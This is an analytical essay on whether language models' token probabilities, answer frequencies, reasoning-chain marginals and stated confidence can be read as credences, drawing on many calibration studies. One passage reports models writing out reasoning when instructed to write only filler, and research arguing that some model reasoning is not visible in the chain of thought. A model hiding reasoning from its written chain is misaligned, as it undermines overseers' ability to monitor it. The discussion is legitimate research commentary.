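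Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, described coins with 101 different biases, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and asked four models for 100 independent tosses of each. Llama 3.1 70B was good at judging whether a set of computer-generated tosses fitted a given bias, but its own tosses often failed the same test, except when the coin was certain to land one way. When the prompt gave the probability of only one outcome, the model's frequencies missed the stated bias by 0.25 on average. Random error in 100 tosses sampled at the stated bias would give an average miss of about 0.03. Giving both probabilities reduced the model's average miss to 0.12, although the two prompts describe the same coin.

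How often a model gives an answer can differ greatly from the probability it states. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to output A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It output A in all 200 calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 0.7 and 0.3. Swapping the probabilities made it output B instead, so it was using the instruction and not simply favouring a letter. On some tasks its top two logits differed by more than 14. Turning a difference of 14 into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

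More runs wouldn't help, because the error is already in the model's probabilities. When Arabi and colleagues told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin had a 0.005 probability of heads, it gave the token "Heads" a probability of 0.678. This fell to 0.041 after they trained it to match stated distributions. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) distinguish random error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of runs n grows, from the difference between the model's distribution and the target, which remains.

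Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. They made 1,000 separate calls for each, at temperature one and with p = 1, as Keeling and Street recommend. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. A test with 1,000 draws can detect fairly small errors, so this result alone doesn't show that the errors were large. But Gu and colleagues found large errors in Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told it to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't predict its choice. In 1,024 calls, it chose server C 70% of the time, server B 30%, and the other two almost never.

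Post-training seems to make the problem worse. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit with reasoning turned off, it put 97% of the probability on two digits. The pretrained version gave every digit between 5% and 14%. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, whose developers released every training stage. Its average total variation distance from the target (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions) rose from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after the three later stages. The pretrained models that Jang and colleagues tested were better but still unreliable, and all of them failed on the two uneven distributions with five options.

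The prompts in most of these experiments contain the numbers, so a model that states the right distribution may only be repeating them. The small Qwen model may have done this. It could usually name the type of distribution and its parameters, but when Arabi and colleagues asked it to write out the probability of each outcome, the results were as wrong as its samples. Jang and colleagues have better evidence that GPT-4o can state a distribution it wasn't given, from 100 survey questions for which the prompt didn't contain the answer. GPT-4o's estimates of how Americans had responded were 0.22 from the real distributions on average, while the pooled answers it gave as 100 different imaginary respondents were 0.46 away.

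Suppose a model says a coin has a 70% chance of heads, recognizes data from such a coin, and outputs "heads" every time someone asks for a toss. If frequency measured credence, the model would be certain that the coin lands heads, which would conflict with everything else it does. An interpretationist can better explain its behavior by attributing to it a credence of 0.7 and a poor ability to produce random outcomes. We already interpret people this way. Xiao and colleagues cite a study in which people who imagined a coin toss were biased by whether the question mentioned heads or tails. We don't conclude that these people thought a fair coin was more likely to land on the side mentioned.

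These experiments show that a model's output frequencies can differ greatly from probabilities it can state and use. They don't directly test ordinary questions, where the model isn't told to answer at random. On those questions, the frequency of "Canberra" could still rise and fall with the model's confidence. But the experiments undermine the idea that models, especially post-trained ones, have a general ability to convert credences into frequencies.

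### Repeated answers and repeated reports

Keeling and Street apply the same method to stated confidence. If someone asks a model 100 times how confident it is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and most replies lie between 93% and 97%, with 95% the most common, we could infer a credence of about 95%. This reasoning is easier to accept than the reasoning from repeated answers, because a person with a credence of 0.95 may well report numbers close to it, with some random variation.

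When a model repeatedly answers the question itself, the split between its answers measures its confidence, so a 50/50 split indicates maximum uncertainty. When it repeatedly reports its confidence instead, the centre of the reports is the measure, and their spread shows how stable they are. A model that reports 50% every time is completely consistent but still as uncertain as it can be about a yes-or-no question. If half its reports are 50% and half are 100%, the average is 75%, but the reports are unstable.

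The random error also differs. With a confidence of 0.75, the share of "Yes" in 100 answers has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If 100 reports have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, their average has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, but that average may still be a poor guide to the model's credence. The result also depends on whether one uses the average or the most common report. If 40% of the reports are 95%, 30% are 90% and 30% are 60%, the most common report is 95% and the average is 83%. Sampling settings affect these numbers too, since a low top-p threshold could remove every report except 95%.

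## If the model reasons before answering, which probability counts?

When a model answers directly, repeated runs differ only in which answer tokens the software draws. Many current models first write a chain of thought, so the probability of the answer depends on text the model has just written. This text can be far longer than the answer. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) report in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that reasoning models averaged about 4,200 tokens per response on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

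### Three probabilities for one answer

Suppose someone asks the made-up model for the capital of Australia and makes it answer at once. "Canberra" gets a probability of 0.55. She then asks ten more times and lets the model reason first. In seven of the chains of reasoning, the model writes that the federal parliament sits in Canberra, and the probability of "Canberra" is then 0.99. In the other three, it writes that the capital must be the largest city, and the probability is then 0.02.

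The direct probability of the answer is 0.55. Its conditional probability, given one particular chain, is 0.99 or 0.02. The marginal answer probability averages the conditional probabilities over all the chains the model might write, weighted by how likely each is. For a question q, an answer a and chains c,

P_marginal(a | q) = Σ P(c | q) × P(a | q, c), over all chains c.

Each term is the probability that the model writes chain c and then gives answer a. One run contains only one chain, so these events are mutually exclusive and we can add their probabilities. If the ten chains are representative, the result is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.699, or about 0.70.

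*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the same definition and points out that the result differs from the model's probability without thinking. The two probabilities follow different texts, so the softmax doesn't make them consistent, just as it doesn't for a statement and its negation.

Intermediate steps can also improve the estimate. *Why think step by step?* (2023) compares direct prediction with averaging over sampled values of intermediate variables, in networks trained on simple synthetic data. Averaging could help a model that has often read that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra and that parliaments sit in capitals, but has seldom read the two together.

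The argument from the training loss doesn't clearly favour the marginal probability. Pretraining rewards good predictions of whatever text comes next, so a perfect model's direct probability would match texts that answer at once, and its marginal probability would match texts that reason first. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes a method that trains a model to maximize the logarithm of the marginal probability of the correct answer. That loss would be a proper scoring rule for the marginal probability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards single outputs, gives no such reason to favour the marginal probability.

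### Counting answers or averaging probabilities

Nobody can list every possible chain of reasoning, so we have to estimate the marginal probability from a sample. The simpler estimate is the share of runs that end with the answer. This is the same sampling frequency as before, except that the model reasons before each answer.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method, which they called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 chains per question and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B reached 74.4% accuracy this way, up from 56.5% with a single chain generated by always picking the most probable token. The share of chains that agreed with the most common answer also correlated strongly with accuracy, so Wang and colleagues suggested using low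 agreement as a sign of low confidence.

The other estimate averages the conditional probabilities. Instead of recording 1 when a run ends with "Canberra" and 0 when it doesn't, one records the probability that "Canberra" had after the chain. Both estimates are right on average, but the second varies less because it removes the randomness of the final draw. If Q is the conditional probability after a randomly sampled chain and p is the marginal probability, the variance of a single count splits into two parts:

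p(1 − p) = average of Q(1 − Q) + variance of Q.

The first part comes from drawing the answer and the second from drawing the chain, and averaging leaves only the second. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellization. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses the same variance argument to estimate a language model's entropy from a few samples. The advantage isn't guaranteed when each sample depends on the last (*Rao-Blackwellization in the MCMC era*, 2021), but separate runs of a language model are independent.

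In the Canberra example, the two parts are 0.0128 and 0.1976. With ten chains, the standard error is 0.145 for counting and 0.141 for averaging, so averaging barely helps. Suppose instead that seven chains gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 and three gave it 0.47. The marginal probability would still be 0.70, but the standard error of the average would be only 0.048. Averaging therefore helps most when the answer is still uncertain at the end of each chain.

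Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each sampled answer by the probability of its whole output, including the chain. On GSM8K this gave PaLM an accuracy of only 59.9%. This weighting counts each chain's probability twice, because a chain that is twice as probable is already sampled twice as often, so the result doesn't estimate the marginal probability. Weights normalized for length gave 74.1%, almost the same as plain voting, because they were nearly equal across outputs.

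### Credence before and after deliberation

Suppose we ask someone whether 17 × 24 is more than 400. Without time to work it out, she might be 60% confident. After a minute with a pencil, she gets 408 and is nearly certain. Both are her credences, at different times. Now suppose that if she repeated the calculation on many mornings, she would conclude that the answer is more than 400 on 95% of them. That 95% is how often her working leads to that conclusion, and it needn't equal her confidence before or after the calculation.

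The direct probability resembles her first reaction, and the conditional probability resembles the conclusion she reaches. The marginal probability describes how the model tends to answer across the different ways it might reason, and no single run contains it. In the Canberra example, no run produces a probability near 0.70. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related distinction between uncertainty about a query before any reasoning path and uncertainty given the path the model took.

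The best argument for using the marginal probability is that beliefs are dispositions. Someone can believe that Canberra is Australia's capital while she is asleep, because of what she would say and do if the question came up. Before the model writes anything, its parameters and the question already fix the probability of every chain, so the 0.70 is a fact about the model at that time. But being disposed to reach a conclusion is different from already believing it. Someone who would conclude that 17 × 24 is more than 400 if she multiplied the numbers may have no opinion before she does.

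If she must bet on the sum at once, she will base the price she pays on her first reaction, but if she can work it out first, she will base it on her conclusion. The 95% would be the right price for someone else betting on which conclusion she will reach.

Under a norm philosophers call the reflection principle, a reasonable person's initial confidence should already match the average of her later conclusions. If she knew that her confidence would average 0.70 after thinking, it would be odd to stay at 0.55. But the principle only helps someone who can predict where her reasoning will lead, and Nakkiran and colleagues give some evidence that models often can't. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 models to predict, straight after a GSM8K question, how the model's own final answers would be distributed. The predictions tended to be worse in the settings where the models were badly calibrated.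 The researchers say that on maths problems that need reasoning, a model usually can't predict its answer until it has finished.

It therefore seems natural to give the model a credence of 0.55 before it reasons and 0.99 or 0.02 afterwards. But the first can be difficult to measure. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes tests in which models were supposed to write filler, such as counting up from 1, instead of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 wrote out their reasoning anyway in about 60% and 90% of their outputs, respectively. The researchers prevented this by writing the beginning of the answer for the model. The direct probability of such a model describes a reply that it would rarely give unless forced.

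### When the written reasoning isn't what produced the answer

The formula for the marginal probability sums over texts, so it is valid whether or not those texts caused the answer. Calling the texts deliberations assumes that they helped cause it. As its title indicates, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* holds that a model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down.

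A chain could also just justify an early guess. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) describes a simple version in which the model draws a first hypothesis and every later step favours it. Suppose the model draws "Canberra" with its direct probability of 0.55, and the chain always raises the probability of the first guess to 1. The marginal probability of "Canberra" is then 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.55. The chain would make the model look surer without changing how often it gives each answer. The conditional probability would be a poor measure of credence, since it would reach 1 whichever guess came first.

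In the Canberra example the marginal probability is 0.70, so this account can't fully explain that case. Hiremath and Hiremath also offer little evidence for it. They tested the effect of longer reasoning on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 47 trick questions, and used the confidence the model stated. Its calibration error fell from 0.104 with about 128 tokens of reasoning to 0.015 with about 2,048, but on their account long chains should make calibration worse. They accept that real models can revise a first guess partway through.

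Even when the reasoning is genuine, the model may simply copy its final answer from it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a planned comparison between token probabilities and stated confidence that ran into this problem. Once the reasoning contains something like "therefore the answer should be C", the probability of "C" as the final answer is strongly biased upwards and mostly measures how likely the model is to repeat its own conclusion. Similarly, a person who has written "408" at the bottom of a page will almost always copy it into the answer box, even if she doubts her working.

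### How certain models look after a chain

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not trained as a reasoning model. The study sampled 64 chains of thought for each of the 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. For each chain, it recorded the margin at the answer, which is the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the most likely other letter. Among chains that disagreed with the most common answer to their question, the median margin was at least 20.4, or odds of about 700 million to 1, and at least three quarters had a margin above 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1.

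The model often gave different letters to the same question in different runs, with near-certainty each time. A single run was right only 34% of the time. Correct answers had a margin above 10 about 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but this came from differences between questions. Bahuguna found no clear difference between correct and wrong answers to the same question. If the conditional probability is the model's credence, the model was nearly certain of incompatible answers in different runs and very badly calibrated.

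Averaging over the chain's tokens doesn't solve the problem. The chains had about 600 tokens, most of which only continued a sentence, and Bahuguna found that their average entropy mostly measures fluency. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) also reports that token confidence was usually above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right, and that it became less calibrated as the reasoning went on.

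Müller and colleagues found that reasoning models from different developers differ in how they spread probability over the final answer letter. In OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral, nearly all the probability went to one letter, and the reasoning chains tended to settle on an option early. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the chains covered several options and the probability stayed more spread out. These two families were calibrated about as well as the pretrained models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that the developers' training methods explain the difference, but they could not test this without access to those methods.

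Qwen3 can run with reasoning on or off using the same parameters. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the 8B version and found that answers with a higher log-probability were more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. The log-probability must therefore at least be interpreted differently in each mode.

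### How well agreement between chains is calibrated

Müller and colleagues compared four measures of confidence and found that only the share of runs that agreed was well calibrated. They sampled ten responses to each prompt from 12 models on science and maths questions, 685,000 responses in all. The models' stated confidence and the probability they gave to "True" when asked to check an answer both clustered near the top of the scale, while a product of token scores fell towards zero for long responses.

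Two features of the design limit how far this result generalises. First, on the multiple-choice sets, the models judged one option at a time as correct or incorrect. With four options, a model that rejected all of them would be right 75% of the time, so these judgements are easier than choosing an answer. Second, the summary statistic was the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. If answers given with confidence 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 were right 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the correlation would be perfect even though the model was badly overconfident. Müller and colleagues do report that the calibration plots look good.

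On harder questions, a model's most common answer can often be wrong even when its chains mostly agree. Bahuguna found that on the GPQA Diamond questions where the chains agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama-3-8B's was right 28.6% of the time, which is close to guessing and lower than when its chains agreed least. These are small, older models, but Althoubi cites a similar result by Ding for GPT-4.1, which was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed.

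Agreement can also understate how likely an answer is to be right. This is why the pretrained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but often had only a weak lead over the others. Suppose someone does a long sum ten times and gets 408 six times and four different wrong results. She should be much more than 60% confident of 408, because the wrong results look like separate slips. The 0.6 is a good estimate of how often a single attempt succeeds, which is all the marginal probability is meant to be, but it is far too low as a credence based on all ten attempts.

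How strongly a vote supports an answer therefore depends on whether wrong runs tend to give the same answer. Althoubi measured this as the probability that two wrong runs on the same question give the same answer. If three wrong runs give "Sydney" and one gives "Melbourne", 3 of the 6 possible pairs match, so the probability is 0.5. He sampled eight answers per question from Qwen3 with reasoning off and with it on. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are sets of maths problems with open answers, and the other two sets are multiple-choice.

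| Questions | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when the model reasoned. Many of the individual differences are uncertain, but when Althoubi kept only questions on which both modes made at least two errors, the pattern held in all nine comparisons that had enough data. Each pair of columns uses the same parameters, so the difference must come from the reasoning. A wrong answer from a reasoning model is therefore more likely to get a large share of the votes. But reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the runs were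 right fell from 37% to 14%.

The results on voting include little about the calibration of averaged conditional probabilities. But when every conditional probability is close to 0 or 1, as in the Canberra example, the average is almost the same as the vote share, so its calibration can hardly differ. Weighting votes by various measures of confidence also made little difference in Althoubi's tests. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and none of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model was reliably more accurate than plain voting.

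### Temperature, prompts and longer reasoning

The marginal probability also depends on how the model produces its chains. The temperature changes which chains the model writes, and its effect depends on how the probability is divided among them, not just on the final probabilities. The same is true of several wordings of one answer. Suppose the first token of the chain decides everything that follows, Canberra has a marginal probability of 0.70, and a single opening leads to Sydney with the other 0.30. At a temperature of 0.5, Canberra rises to 0.84 if one opening leads to it, but falls to 0.44 if seven equally likely openings do.

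Most of the experiments did not use temperature one. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7, usually sampling from only the 40 most probable tokens. Bahuguna used 0.7, and Althoubi used 0.6 with a top-p threshold of 0.95. Their vote shares estimate the marginal probability under those settings. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at temperature one, so a raised temperature can't explain the weak leads they found on GSM8K.

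The probability of an answer also depends on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues gave PaLM eight worked examples, it solved 56.5% of GSM8K problems with a single chain of reasoning. When they only told it to reason step by step, it solved 43.0%. A change in accuracy this large means that the probabilities of the answers changed too. One could average over prompts, but that would require choosing how to weight them, as with averaging over wordings of the question.

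We must also choose how long to let the model reason. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) found that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 stopped improving after about 256 tokens of reasoning. On the harder AIME problems, many chains of reasoning didn't reach an answer at any token limit. If a tenth of the chains never finish, the marginal probabilities of the answers sum to 0.9. Dividing each by 0.9 makes them sum to 1, but it ignores the runs in which the model may have been most unsure.

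Experiments have given conflicting results on whether longer reasoning improves calibration, and most of them use the confidence that models state. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that calibration improved as models of about 32 billion parameters reasoned, but making them continue by adding "Wait" did not necessarily improve it further. *Don't Think Twice!* (2025) found the opposite trend when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how confident experts are in scientific statements. On statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the model's average overconfidence rose from 6 to 21 percentage points as its reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens. Because the model was judging the experts' confidence, it may have been wrong about the experts without being overconfident in its own answer.

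One could let the model reason until it stops on its own, as the counterpart of using the training temperature. Althoubi cites experiments by Ghosal and colleagues in which making reasoning models continue past their normal stopping point made their answers more varied and less accurate. This gives some reason to treat the natural stopping point as special. But developers train models to reason for a certain length, partly to save computation, and often let users choose among several levels of effort. Each level has its own natural stopping point, and so its own marginal probability.

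## Do output probabilities express confidence about the world or only what to say?

Every candidate so far except stated confidence comes from the probabilities of the words a model might write. Wagner and Abend object that these are probabilities that the model will say something, which needn't equal the probability that it is true. If they are right, changing the tokens, temperature or averaging won't in general turn the output probabilities into confidence about the world, and we should ask the model to report a probability instead.

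### Three tasks and one coin

Wagner and Abend distinguish three tasks: estimating how often people write something, giving a correct response, and estimating the probability of an event. Their example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails, say 70% of the time.

A model that estimates the distribution of text should give "heads" a probability equal to its frequency in that text, which depends on people's writing habits as well as on the coin. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and writers report every heads but only half of the tails, "heads" makes up 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.15) = 82% of the reports. Wagner and Abend cite a finding by Paik and colleagues that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one.

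A model that has to predict the toss should behave differently. Suppose it says "heads" with probability q and scores a point whenever it is right. Its expected score is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. Always saying "heads" makes it right 70% of the time, whereas matching the coin's frequency makes it right only 58% of the time. The best output distribution would be the same for a coin that lands heads 51% or 99% of the time, so nobody could read the coin's bias off it.

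A model that estimates the probability of the event can write "70%". Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction. If the model believes the probability is 0.7, it is most accurate when it writes "70%" every time, so aiming for accuracy no longer hides what it believes.

| Task | Ideal output for the coin |
|---|---|
| Estimate the distribution of text | "Heads" with probability 0.82, given the writing habits above |
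| Predict the outcome | "Heads" with probability 1 |
| Estimate the probability of the event | The text "70%" |

A small change to the prompt can change the task. Suppose "are" follows "The keys to the cabinet" in 80% of texts. A model completing the sentence should give "are" a probability of 0.8. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to come next, the model should ideally give "are" a probability of 1, because "are" is the correct answer.

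A model trained only to be right should also answer "Yes" to "Is it the case that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" with probability 1, whether it is 51% or 99% confident. For such a model, neither the Minimal Assent Connection nor the sampling frequency could distinguish the two degrees of confidence.

### Is overconfidence a category error?

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the ideal predictor gives "heads" a probability of 1 and is right 70% of the time, so its calibration error is 0.3. A researcher who reads its output probability as confidence would call it badly overconfident, although no predictor could be right more often. Wagner and Abend think much of the research on calibration makes this mistake, which they call a category error. Studies have found that post-training makes models overconfident, and in their view we should expect this result when models are trained to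 give the best response.

Wagner and Abend apply the same point to a 2024 study by Yona and colleagues, which compared how firmly models word their answers with how probable those answers are. Suppose one model states a person's date of birth outright, and another gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. Yona and colleagues would expect the first model to assign the date a higher probability. Wagner and Abend reply that if neither model has a better guess, both should answer with that date every time.

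This argument is convincing for a model that only maximizes accuracy, but developers usually also penalize moving away from the pretrained distribution. Suppose the pretrained probability of "heads" equals the coin's bias p, a correct prediction earns 1 point, and the penalty has weight b = 0.2. The expected reward for "heads" exceeds that for "tails" by 2p − 1, so the best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the pretrained odds of "heads" by exp((2p − 1) ÷ 0.2).

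| Coin's probability of heads | Probability of "heads" after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.99 |

The trained probabilities are too high, but they still rise with the coin's bias. Wagner and Abend's argument gives no reason to expect output probabilities to be calibrated after such training, but it leaves open whether they contain information about confidence.

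Real models may not follow either ideal consistently. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) tested six models at temperature one, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a coin-flip task, the models differed greatly in whether they chose at random or settled on one answer. When estimating a person's life expectancy, all six gave varied answers. So we can't assume that an output is the model's best guess, or that it is a random draw from its credences over possible answers.

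Anyone who wants to treat output probabilities as credences also can't use the charge of a category error to excuse poor calibration, because the charge implies that these probabilities don't measure the model's confidence.

### Does a pretrained model have beliefs?

The argument about prediction is weaker for models that have only been pretrained, because their loss rewards matching frequencies. It still applies when such a model imitates people who were trying to guess correctly, because their guesses would also favour the most likely outcome. Hofweber and colleagues raise the separate problem that these models may have no beliefs at all.

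Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states can represent the world, but say that not every representation is a belief. Someone who wrongly believes that she is the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs but not for imagining. They argue that the standard for a pretrained model's internal states is whether they help to predict the training text, not whether they are true. If a false but simpler picture of the world predicted the text better, the states that made up that picture would be correct by this standard.

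Hofweber and colleagues think other kinds of training can give a model beliefs. If human raters reward truthful answers, being true can become part of what the model's states are for. The same could happen if a camera connects the model to its surroundings, or if developers choose the training text for its truth. Text that merely happens to be true would not be enough. They admit that it is unclear exactly what gives a state truth as its standard, and that raters reward what they believe to be true, which may be false.

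One difficulty is that a similar argument seems to apply to people. Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and a useful falsehood could have served that purpose as well as a truth, yet people have beliefs. Perhaps our mental states are judged by whether they're true because they usually help us by being true. But a pretrained model's picture of the world may also help it predict text mostly by being true, so we would need to know why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the model.

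The argument also makes belief depend on the developers' purposes. Suppose two companies train identical models on the same text, all of it true. The first company chose the text because it was true, while the second chose true text by luck. According to Hofweber and colleagues, only the first company's model has a claim to beliefs on this basis, although both models would answer every question the same way. An interpretationist could agree only by counting a model's history as part of its situation.

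If the argument succeeds, pretrained models have no beliefs for their output probabilities to measure, yet they are often the models whose output probabilities best match their accuracy. Post-training for truthfulness could give a model beliefs, but post-training also often makes this match worse.

### What a match with accuracy establishes

Both arguments face the obvious objection that output probabilities often track accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues tested pretrained models and found that answers given in 70% of samples were right about 70% of the time. That match would be surprising if the probabilities had nothing to do with the world.

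The match shows that the output probabilities carry information about the world. But Hofweber and colleagues point out that tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, and the snow has no beliefs. A number can also be calibrated without being anyone's degree of belief. Suppose that whenever 70% of the students in a class choose an answer, that answer is right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. The share of students is then perfectly calibrated, even if every student is certain of her choice.

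Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of the match doesn't require a belief about accuracy either. They note that the model has to predict which answer it is likely to give, but not which answer is correct. A model could therefore become calibrated without any internal representation of how likely its answer is to be true.

An interpretationist may not need such a representation. If the same number also explained when the model double-checks an answer, asks for help or takes a risk, its match with accuracy would help make a good case for calling it a credence. The snow has no comparable behaviour to explain. But the match alone doesn't show whether the number explains anything else the model does.

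### Asking for a probability

Wagner and Abend propose asking the model for a probability instead. In the abstract listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, they call this the only theoretically sound method. In the more cautious text of May 2026, they call it a sound method and make an exception for probability estimators that developers train separately. They accept that the probabilities models report are often poorly calibrated, but attribute this to a fault in the model's knowledge or reasoning, which better training could fix. To make output probabilities match events, however, developers would have to change the training text or the loss.

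ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the reports of 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The prompt asked for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, with 25 as the right value for a random guess among the four options. The questions covered maths, spatial reasoning, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that the models had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The score was the average Brier score, counting only the probability stated for the chosen answer.

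| Respondent | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing with a stated 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so a low score could come just from knowing the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had reported 82.7% for every answer, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143. Its actual score was better, so it must have reported higher confidence, on average, when it was right than when it was wrong. Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting 25% each time. The human result is only a rough comparison, since it comes from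 one volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question.

Models tended to report 25% on the unknowable questions, even when they guessed right far more often. They may have detected that they were guessing, but they may also have taken the number from the prompt. ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that the reports may partly reflect how models follow instructions and how the prompt frames the question.

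Reports can be much worse on harder tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, then give each a probability of success. The model gave an average probability of 61.7% but succeeded on only 10.3% of the conjectures. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the score of about 0.09 it would have received by reporting 10% every time.

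The gap may be larger than it would be on a random set of conjectures, because the model chose the ones it rated most promising, and these will include many whose difficulty it underestimated. But a perfectly calibrated model would succeed as often as it predicted even on problems it chose this way. So if the model's reports express its confidence, it was badly overconfident about these conjectures.

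### Training the reported number

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for reporting an accurate probability. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, describe a method that does. The model answers a question and then writes a confidence between 0% and 100%. Before it picks the number, the method takes the logits of the 101 possible numbers and applies a softmax to them, which gives each number i a probability qᵢ. The loss is

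Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)², over i from 0 to 100,

where y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its number from those probabilities.

Suppose answers to questions of a certain kind are right with probability r. The expected loss for reporting a probability c is then

r(1 − c)² + (1 − r)c² = (c − r)² + r(1 − r),

which is lowest when c = r. If r is 0.7, always writing "70%" costs 0.21 on average and always writing "100%" costs 0.30. Writing "40%" half the time and "100%" the other half also costs 0.30, although the average report is correct. The model therefore does best by putting all its probability on the number closest to r, as Li, Wu and colleagues prove.

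After ideal training, the model gives the token "70" a probability of 1, but it is reporting 70% confidence in its answer. If we took the token's probability as the model's confidence, we would conclude that it was certain of its answer, when it is certain at most about which number to write.

Li, Wu and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 examples from HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, and tested them on that set and four others. Average calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral-8B. On HotpotQA itself, Llama's error fell from 0.48 to 0.04. The reports also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, but only moderately, with Llama's average AUROC rising from 0.59 to 0.67.

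Training of this kind could reveal confidence that the model already had, or it could teach the model to estimate its accuracy. The models seem to have learned more than a habit of writing certain digits. When the prompt asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a percentage, the trained models still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the original models did.

But even excellent calibration doesn't establish that a number expresses the confidence of the model whose answers it describes. In another experiment, Li, Wu and colleagues trained Llama to judge GPT-4o's answers. Llama's estimates were better calibrated than GPT-4o's own reports, with an average calibration error of 0.10 compared with 0.16, but they clearly weren't GPT-4o's credences.

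### Generated text and imitation

A stated confidence is generated text, so the model has output probabilities for the different numbers it might write. The original problem seems to recur here in a less serious form. It is less serious because we read the confidence from the number itself, not from how often the model writes it.

A model's stated confidence also depends on the text before it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how the model usually writes its reasoning, then its answer, then its confidence. The stated confidence is therefore about one answer that the model has just argued for. A model that reports 95% for "Canberra" might have answered "Sydney" on another run, and the 95% need not reflect that.

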